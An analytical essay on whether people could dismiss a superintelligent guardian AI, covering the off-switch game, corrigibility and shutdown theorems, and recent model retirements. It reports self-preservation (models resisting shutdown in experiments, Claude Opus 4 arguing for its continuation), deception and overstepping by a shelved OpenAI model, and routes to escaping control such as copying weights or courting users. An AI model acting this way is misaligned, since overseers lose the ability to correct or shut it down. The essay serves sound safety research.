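People can remove an AI that is too weak to resist, but Rost thinks such weakness contradicts the assumption that the AI is superintelligent. That seems too quick, because in McMahon and Slantchev's model a brilliant agent can be weak if it has almost no resources. A system that only verifies treaties needs very good judgement but no robots. Rost's worry still applies if the system could use its intelligence to gain resources, for example by persuading people or breaking into computers. A guardian like the Nanny can't be kept weak, because it needs overwhelming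 force to do its job.

Finally, the AI might decide to accept removal because it reasons that it governs better when people trust it, and that they trust it more if they can remove it. Rost leaves this possibility open, though he is unsure whether it differs from valuing the constraint itself. It does seem to differ, because an AI that accepts removal to keep people's trust will do so only while their trust is useful to it. Early Roman dictators needed a good reputation after they left office, but a guardian that could run the world without anyone's cooperation would not need people's trust. Researchers have used formal models such as the off-switch game to look for other reasons why an AI might choose to accept shutdown.

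Rost applies six tests to the arrangement and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. He counts corrigibility as a technical problem that research might still solve, so he leaves open whether people could remove such an authority. But one of the structural failures also concerns removal. On the republican view of freedom that Rost borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit, anyone who could interfere with people at will dominates them, even if he never interferes. A kind guardian whom they cannot dismiss would therefore still dominate them.

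### Is the result built in?

Rost raises an objection to his own method. He takes his tests from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge those who govern them. He applies the tests to an AI defined as beyond human understanding, so the AI predictably fails.

He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely satisfy the test of accountability, for example, while a secret algorithm that American courts used in sentencing partly failed the test of legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed them. His other reply, which is better, accepts that the theory has these commitments and asks of each failure whether it reveals a problem with the AI or a gap in the theory. On that reading, his main finding is that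 political theory has always relied on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds, an assumption that never needed to be stated.

The argument is still partly circular. Rost calls an asymmetry radical when it is large enough to weaken the checks that work on existing institutions, so radical asymmetry weakens them by definition. Whether a given AI has reached that point, and whether the checks would fail together or one at a time, are questions of fact.

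### Several guardians

Rost analyses a single AI because it is the simplest case, but he thinks any workable arrangement would need several that check one another. If one failed or people had to switch it off, the others could carry on and might also help to remove it. Suppose there are three guardians, each of strength 900, while people's defences have strength 1. People tell one guardian to leave and offer it a retirement worth 0.45. As before, resisting lowers its payoff by 0.1.

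| What the other two do | Chance of successful resistance | Value of resisting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defend the order | 0.33 | 0.23 | leaves |
| One defends it, one stands aside | 0.50 | 0.40 | leaves |
| Both stand aside | 0.999 | 0.90 | resists |

With these numbers, the arrangement still works if one guardian stands aside, but if both do, it fails and people are in Bazoum's position. The guardians might also prefer one another's company to human supervision, particularly if each expected to be removed next.

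Goertzel's reply to Omohundro also counts against having several guardians. He thought the Nanny would be safe from a drive for power partly because it would have no equals to compete with. Three equally strong guardians would give each one the competitors he wanted to avoid, and his Nanny would be under orders to stop anyone building the other two.

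## The off-switch game: an AI that prefers to accept shutdown

A guardian AI that nobody can force out might still leave because it expects a good life afterwards or values obedience for its own sake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that accepts shutdown without either motive. It wants only what is best for a certain person but is unsure what that is, so her order to switch off gives it useful information.

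### Deferring to a good judge

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can carry out its plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait while she either approves it or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to both players. The plan is worth the same amount to both, but only the human knows that amount.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2, on average. If the human always recognises a bad plan, waiting yields 10 when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, or 6 on average. The robot therefore leaves her the switch, which is worth 4 more to it than acting at once because she prevents an expected loss of 4.

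Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The proof works like the standard result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. It requires the shutdown to carry information, so a robot would have no such reason to accept the risk of losing power at random, for instance in a lightning strike.

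This argument does not depend on the robot's strength. The robot can disable the switch with certainty and loses nothing by it, so p is 1 and c is 0 in the compliance condition. Threats fail against such an agent, but the order can still work because it changes how good the robot thinks its own plan is.

### When the AI knows better

However, the human may misjudge the plan. If this happens with probability e for good and bad plans alike, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

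| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.001 |

With these payoffs, the robot waits only for someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Suppose a human who errs 10 percent of the time orders it to stop. If the robot was 60 percent sure of its plan, it becomes only about 14 percent sure after she objects. Carrying on would then be worth about −7.1, so it stops. If it was 99 percent sure, it is still about 92 percent sure, because it thinks she has probably made a mistake. Carrying on is then worth about 8.3, so it ignores her.

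Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off. But a superintelligence acting as a guardian might have equally good reason to see all of humanity as being like that toddler.

Their own model of human error is more favorable to people because it assumes that most of their mistakes are about unimportant decisions. With one setting of the model, a person misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 about 12 percent of the time and a plan worth 1 or −1 about 45 percent of the time. People would then be good at stopping a guardian's worst mistakes, which seems doubtful if the plan is too complicated for them to see how bad it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's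 choice depends on only five statistics.

A perfectly rational person can also make the wrong decision if she lacks the AI's evidence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when both sides have private information, giving more information to either side, even to the person, can make the AI defer less.

Designers could instead try to keep the AI unsure of what people want. This makes it less useful, because an AI serves people best when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The AI would also have to stay uncertain while it learned. A guardian that had watched people for decades would probably know their preferences well and have little left to learn from an order to stop. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell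 and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch and consult that source.

### Errors the AI does not suspect

Uncertainty helps only if the possibilities the AI considers include the true one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn the answer from people, but it would still resist their attempts to stop it from drugging them.

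Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned this worry into a game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky action's value. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the AI reads the −50 as +54. A faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it. This loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which even perfect results in all the others could not offset.

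Adding an option to shut down does not help, because a faulty AI has no incentive to use it. The human does much better if the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, regardless of what it judges to be good. She can then order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But this also fails if the AI can avoid situations in which her command would take effect.

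Carey's main point is that people need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed. A switch that works only if the programmers have described human values without error will fail at the same time as everything else. He therefore argues for designs that depend on one small, carefully checked component.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans makes the more basic objection that the robot allows shutdown because it shares the human's interests, so there was no conflict to resolve. This is a little harsh, since principals also dismiss well-meaning agents who are mistaken, and the game does cover those. But the game offers no protection against a guardian whose aims differ from people's.

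### Corrigibility and indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least these conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
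- It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

This requires much more than leaving when told to. The last condition matters for replacement because an agent's subordinates can resist on its behalf, as General Musharraf's did.

Soares and colleagues would rather build an AI that never has an incentive to resist shutdown than penalise one for resisting. They argue that a penalty is not enough, because the AI would still want to resist and would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty did not cover.

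In a simple case, people can press a button to shut an agent down. The agent has one set of payoffs for its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the payoffs for shutting down are lower, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if they are higher, it has a reason to cause one, perhaps by doing something alarming. To remove both incentives, the payoffs have to match exactly and keep matching as the agent's prospects change.

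The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a correction called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives an extra payment of

f = E(work, if nobody presses) − E(shutdown, if someone presses),

where E stands for the payoff the agent expects. If it expects 10 from working and 4 from shutting down, f is 6. This is like a pension that adjusts itself so that retirement is always worth exactly as much as the general's post. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not pay anything to change the chance of a press.

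An agent that is compensated for whatever it would lose in a shutdown has no incentive to keep its creations under control. Soares and colleagues describe such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command causes it the slightest inconvenience, it leaves the command out, because the compensation would cover any loss this caused in a shutdown. The agent could therefore accept its own shutdown and leave the machines running.

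The compensation also encourages the agent to cheat by arranging its own shutdown after every bad outcome. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press would rise to 10, and the agent would get 10 whichever way the coin lands. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the compensation might fix this, but that the problem with the agent's creations would be harder to solve.

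### Why a useful agent cares about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is not limited to Armstrong's method. The theorems concern any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, most of which look harmless. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

According to his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. An agent is therefore safe only if it has no preference between the two.

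The Second Theorem shows how rare that is. Suppose an AI discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, either early or late, and prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair an early-shutdown outcome with a late-shutdown one. If the AI can rank every pair of outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 facts with a late one, adding one fact to either side gives it a preference.

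Thornley's Third Theorem is about patience, the willingness to give up something now for a larger gain later. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the shutdown button later. A guardian with a long-term mandate would need a great deal of patience.

Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems leave out the effect of the request itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when he tells it to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The AI might take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the off-switch game, or it might simply care about doing what people ask. Thornley's First Theorem excludes the second possibility by assuming that the agent does not mind tampering with the shutdown button in itself.

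Thornley makes that assumption because he doubts anyone could verify that an AI had learned a strong and general aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that people need such an aversion only if the AI is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after they have emphatically warned it not to, and he sees no argument that it would be. He is right that the theorems do not prove it would be. But his first suggestion works only if the AI takes the warning seriously as evidence, which the robot that was 99 percent sure of its plan did not do.

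### Having no preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the requirement that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and proposes training AI systems to have preferences only between lives of the same length. For example, such an agent that values facts prefers more facts to fewer if it shuts down at noon in both cases. It has no preference between a life that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight, however many facts either contains.

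He illustrates this with an AI that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and it can put the effort needed to make one paperclip into resisting.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never accepts a loss to change when it shuts down, and behaves as if it had no influence over the date. The result holds even though the agent's goal is worthless to people, which is the main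 advantage of this approach over the off-switch game.

The proof requires that the agent give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, but he discusses exceptions. The AI might accidentally build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, so people should have several ways to shut it down. It might also take successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make many more paperclips. He replies that it would then put very little effort into resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence, and so would almost certainly fail. This is reassuring about a weak agent, but a guardian superintelligence might succeed with very little effort.

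*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tests a way to train such agents. An agent plays the same small game many times and earns less if it keeps choosing the same length of life. With two lengths to choose from and the paper's usual setting, an agent that has chosen the short life twice has its next reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses short again and by about 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the two. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

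The training carried over to new games. Agents that moved around grids of up to 25 squares scored about 0.75 for neutrality in layouts they had never seen. An agent that chose both lengths equally often would score 1, and one that chose the same length about 79 percent of the time would score about 0.75. A language model that answered written versions of the game scored 0.96. The grid agents were also 11 to 18 percent better than conventionally trained ones at collecting coins in the time they had. This is early evidence from toy problems, and none of the experiments involved trying to dismiss an agent that could refuse.

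Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up a lot of reward. In one game, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press a button for extra time and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a neutral one chooses at random between the two and averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average only 51. Cullen and colleagues still count it as perfectly useful because they compare it with the best possible result for each length of life. Thornley expects the random choices to disappear outside training, where every option leaves some chance of an early or a late shutdown. The agent could then invest for the long term like any other.

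The AI would still not sacrifice anything to stay in operation, which could be a serious weakness in a guardian. If terrorists tried to shut it down, it would have no more reason to stop them than to stop its principal, unless its designers managed to make it treat sabotage differently from shutdown. It also would not sacrifice anything to repair a broken off switch, so it would fall short of full corrigibility.

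### A value that no reward can outweigh

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an ordinary reward cannot produce all of corrigibility. The proof considers agents that add up a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent can switch itself off, which gives a reward of 0 forever. It can also tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the most it could normally get.

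Suppose the best normal reward is 1 per step and each step counts 90 percent as much as the one before. Perfect work forever is then worth 10. If the agent tampers and earns 2.1 per step from then on, it gets about 19, so it would rather tamper than work or switch off. The paper proves that no single reward of this kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button in every environment where such options exist.

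Its solution is to keep safety separate from the task by giving the agent several values, including deference to people, ranked so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a breach of safety. In the compliance condition, v is then larger than anything the agent could gain by resisting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also looks beyond ordinary rewards, to "non-Archimedean" utilities, in which some values outweigh any quantity of others. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and combines uncertainty about her wishes with the gaps in preference that Thornley uses.

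These designs show that the right preferences are mathematically possible, but people still have to give them to a real AI and check that it has them. *Core Safety Values* proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay safe after being hacked, although people can check this for a limited number of steps.

Another design would stop an AI before it became strong enough to be a guardian. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down and keeping it in an inner and an outer box, with a shutdown button between them. Once the AI can escape the inner box, it presses the button. This works only if the AI pursues the goal, becomes able to escape the inner box before it is dangerous, and does not gain abilities so suddenly that it skips that stage. The developers must also not continue as before once it has shut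 down, though a government that urgently needed a guardian might well do so.

### What developers ask of their models

Leading developers now write down how they want their models to respond to correction. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. A model may object to a correction or a shutdown and decline to take part in things it considers wrong, but it should not try to prevent retraining or shutdown by lying, sabotaging work or escaping.

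Anthropic does not want this priority to depend on the model doubting its own judgement. The constitution allows that a model might be right that resisting would do good, and might even know it. But people would not have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust the model anyway. This differs from the off-switch game, where the robot defers only because it is unsure. Anthropic is asking for a v large enough that even a model 99 percent sure of its plan would stop.

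On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. In the 2025 version, OpenAI was more specific about shutdown, telling models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

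A written instruction to accept shutdown does not guarantee that a model will comply. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting entirely and o3 resisted in 2 percent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction overrode all others reduced its resistance to 2 percent of runs.

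Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied with shutdown if the instructions explained how. The models also complied when told that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and that an experiment with maths problems is weak evidence about catastrophes. That seems fair, though the models are now more than a year old and a guardian's principal might not get a second chance to word the order better.

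Developers also need the training to work in situations it did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some training does. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits.

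In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Dismissing a guardian that could refuse to go would be very unlike the training examples, because no developer can safely rehearse it.

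## Retiring Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o, 2025–2026

AI developers already dismiss AI systems, though much weaker ones than a guardian would be. They withdraw older models every few months, which is easy because they control the computers the models run on. Two retirements drew particular attention. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 on unusually generous terms, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after users objected, and later withdrew it again.

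### How a developer removes a model

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what people send it. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, run them on computers they own or rent, and let customers send requests over the internet. To dismiss a model, the company stops running it for customers. The company doesn't need the model's cooperation, and the model, unlike a commander, has no subordinates who might stay loyal to it.

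Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how the company retires a model. Anthropic first declares the model "deprecated", which means that it still works but has a recommended replacement and usually a retirement date. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. Anthropic retired eight models this way between January and November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, so a model may keep working there after Anthropic has retired it.

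Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, so a model can be retired without anyone finding fault with it. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, which resembles the end of an officer's tour of duty. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

A principal can announce a dismissal so far ahead only if the agent can't use the time to resist. General Tchiani used the weeks before his expected dismissal to sound out other commanders. A model that can't stop its retirement gains nothing from a warning. In the compliance condition, its chance of resisting successfully, p, is close to 0, so resisting is worth about −c, and the model has no reason to resist even if retirement is worth nothing to it.

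### Anthropic's promises of November 2025

Anthropic has begun to offer its models good terms, although a principal in this position doesn't have to. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised that for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily inside the company. It will also interview each model it retires about the model's development and use, and record any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences.

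Some of Anthropic's concerns about retiring models have little to do with control. Users grow fond of particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also thinks retirement might matter morally for the models, though it calls this the most speculative of its concerns.

Anthropic's safety reason is that some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially if the new model would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical methods, but when the scenario left it no other option, it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic trains its models to respond better and asks them in its constitution to accept shutdown, but it also wants to make real retirements less alarming to them.

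That can be sensible even for a principal who is certain to win, because a model acts on its belief about p, which may be wrong. If it mistakenly thinks it can prevent its replacement, it may do damage trying. Better terms make an attempt less attractive, and so does a legitimate way to object, which the interview provides in a weak form.

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, an informal name for the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, before retiring it. The model was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and to give more help to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a pilot support page. Granting these requests took few resources, and the company had said it would look for responses of that kind.

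### What stored weights are worth

Keeping the weights makes retirement milder than deletion, because the company could run the model again. How much this does for compliance depends partly on what happens to a model that resists and fails. The first section gave a defeated general a payoff of 0. If the agent instead keeps something worth f after a failed attempt, it leaves when

d ≥ p + (1 − p)f − c.

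Suppose a model values staying in service at 1, deletion at 0, and storage at 0.25, because a stored model might return one day. Suppose also that it believes it could prevent its retirement with probability 0.3, and that trying would lower its payoff by 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether today's models have preferences stable enough to measure like this.

| Company's policy | Value of accepting | Value of resisting | Response |
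|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every retired model | 0 | 0.20 | resists |
| Store every retired model | 0.25 | 0.375 | resists |
| Store only models that did not resist | 0.25 | 0.20 | accepts |

If every model is stored, a model can gain 0.125 by resisting, down from 0.20. Some gain remains because a model that resists and fails is stored too. Anthropic's promise likewise has no exception for models that misbehave. Deleting those models would give the others a stronger reason to comply. But researchers would lose their best evidence of what had gone wrong, and a model that had already begun to resist would have no reason to stop, like a leader who keeps fighting because he would face trial if he stopped.

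Because the old model is stored, the company can also bring it back if the new one turns out to be worse, which Sultan Mahmud could not have done with the Janissaries. Sparing a dismissed rival is usually dangerous, but stored weights pose little danger because they can't do anything unless somebody runs them.

The model has to rely on Anthropic to keep its public promise. Anthropic would lose some trust if it broke the promise, but a retired model could do nothing about it. The promise also lasts only as long as the company exists.

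### Claude Opus 3 keeps some of its work

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process. The company announced the retirement on 30 June 2025 and carried it out on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still talk to the model, and outside developers can ask for access. Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available because researchers found it interesting and many people loved its character, which the company describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues.

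When Anthropic interviewed Opus 3 about its retirement, the model said it was "at peace" and hoped that its "spark" would survive in some form in later models. It also wanted to go on sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and Opus 3 agreed. The company planned to publish an essay each week for at least three months. Staff would read each essay and post it by hand, but they would not edit the essays and would rarely veto one.

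The Decoder reported this and wrote in its headline that Anthropic "can't stop humanizing" its models. Anthropic concedes that the arrangement may sound whimsical. It also acknowledges that the context, the model's trust in the company and the model's confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias its answers. Opus 3's calm reply is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it could refuse retirement.

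The terms were also far better than most models can expect. Anthropic removed Opus 3 from its regular service, but the model kept an audience and some of its work. Anthropic has not promised the same to other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. A guardian deciding whether to trust an offer of retirement would have to consider whether its principal would treat it like Opus 3 or like the seven other models that Anthropic retired by November.

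### Users bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users objected strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers.

In its later announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to another model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking. OpenAI used this feedback to change the personality of its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users more control over how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

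On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate GPT-4o's following, since OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. This time OpenAI removed it as planned. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it in their own programs through OpenAI's API. On 11 March, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, a model it had adjusted partly to please GPT-4o's admirers.

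There is no sign that GPT-4o did anything to save itself in August 2025. OpenAI could have kept it switched off, but that was unattractive because ChatGPT subscribers who missed it could cancel at once. The crowds that cheered General MacArthur had no such leverage and could not give him back his command. So an agent with very little strength of its own can survive a dismissal if its principal depends on people who want the agent to stay.

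OpenAI succeeded in retiring GPT-4o on its second attempt, after it won over most of these people. The newer models had some of the qualities that GPT-4o's users missed, and the old model stayed available while people changed their habits. Mahmud also courted the Janissaries' usual supporters before he moved against the corps, although his methods were otherwise very different.

A model that wanted to stay in service could deliberately try to win supporters by being charming, making itself hard to replace and mentioning to its users that it would soon be retired. It could do this without breaking any rule or touching its own off switch. Developers might find such an attempt hard to recognise, because they also want their models to be pleasant and useful.

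### OpenAI declines to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can avoid this problem by rejecting a model before anyone comes to rely on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back.

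*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account that the model failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. This ability made the model attractive, but it would also have made its misconduct more dangerous.

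The decision deprived OpenAI of a product but was easy to enforce. The public had not used the model, so there were no attached users to protest. OpenAI could keep offering GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI gave up little compared with a ruler who declines to hire a dangerous general and has to face her enemies alone.

This safeguard works only if the tests reveal the fault. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra deceiving people, but a model that deceived them more skilfully might have passed. A model can also do harm before its release. Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

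That was a dismissal for serious misconduct, and OpenAI did not need to negotiate. The model had helped to break into another company's systems, but OpenAI presumably still controlled the computers it ran on. If the model had copied its weights to machines elsewhere and kept itself running there, OpenAI could not have ended the model's work by switching off the copy on its own computers.

### Do retirements damage alignment?

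Anima Labs, a research group founded by Antra Tessera and Janus, argues that companies should avoid retiring models. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) gives several reasons, some of them moral. Its safety argument is that developers and models are playing a repeated game. New models learn about the world partly from text describing how companies treated earlier ones. If that text suggests that a well-behaved model is treated no better than a badly behaved one, Tessera and Janus expect training to favour models that see their developers as opponents.

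They add that training a model not to express a wish to survive may hide the wish without removing it, which would make it harder for safety researchers to detect. Rapid turnover could also favour models that pursue short-term gains over those that make lasting commitments, since no model would be in use for long.

Their main evidence is *Still Alive*, a set of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models. Three AI models from different companies conducted the interviews, and the researchers varied the interviewers' tone. The Claude models commonly expressed aversion to being ended. Claude Opus 4 described the thought of ending as "a tightening. A pulling-back." Concern about the end of the current conversation rose sharply with the Claude 4 models, stayed high in the 4.5 generation and softened in 4.6.

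In November, Starlight (2026) returned to the subject in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for Anima Labs that the founders had not reviewed. Many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, while newer ones are significantly less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, in ways that damage how they think and feel, though Anthropic might take the change as progress.

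The change has at least three possible explanations. Training may have made newer models more willing to retire, it may have taught them to keep quiet about their objections, or they may have become better at recognising this kind of interview and giving the expected answer. We cannot tell these apart from the interviews alone. Tessera and Janus note that the 4.6 models were more restrained in expressing themselves, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. The theory is also hard to test if strong and mild aversion both count as signs of harm. A better test would compare what models do when they have a real chance to interfere with their replacement, or look for the relevant motives inside them.

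Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about retirement varied greatly with the setting. Anthropic found it broadly neutral, yet it had the highest aversion score of any model in the Anima Labs study. Tessera and Janus think the discrepancy discredits the calm answer, but it could equally discredit the distressed one, because by their own account answers about retirement depended on the interviewer more than anything else they measured. A principal therefore cannot learn d, the value of retirement to the agent, just by asking the agent.

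One objection is that retirement is reversible as long as somebody keeps the weights. Tessera and Janus answer that storage doesn't preserve the model's relationships with its users, who will move on to other systems, and that being able to bring a model back is worth little if nobody ever does. They are right that a company can promise to store a model without promising to bring it back, but storing a model still differs from deleting it. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, which neither could have done after deleting the weights.

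Tessera and Janus also consider the argument that firmness is safer, because nobody gains by threatening companies that retire models whatever the models or their admirers do. They reply that the pressure would shift to other concessions. The GPT-4o case gives each side some support. The protest won the model another six months and changed its successors, so people learned that pressure could work. OpenAI still retired the model, after meeting some of the protesters' demands in another way.

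Tessera and Janus propose basing a model's retirement date on demand, or handing old models to an independent foundation. They report that when Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.6, it was still more popular than several newer models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. For present models, a foundation might be a cheap improvement. But if the model were a guardian, each additional holder of its weights could restart it after its principal had dismissed it.

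### A guardian on its own computers

The developer's control over the computers matters more than any of these terms, and a guardian might well escape that control. A guardian running in a company's data centre would stop protecting the world if the company went bankrupt, an attacker cut the power or a dishonest employee switched it off. Its designers would therefore have good reasons to give it protected computers, its own power supply and copies in several places, and each of these precautions would also make it harder to dismiss.

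If the guardian controlled the computers it runs on, the principal's copy of the weights would be of little use, because deleting that copy or no longer running it would leave the guardian's other copies working. Giving 60 days of notice, which is harmless with a present-day model, would give the guardian time to prepare.

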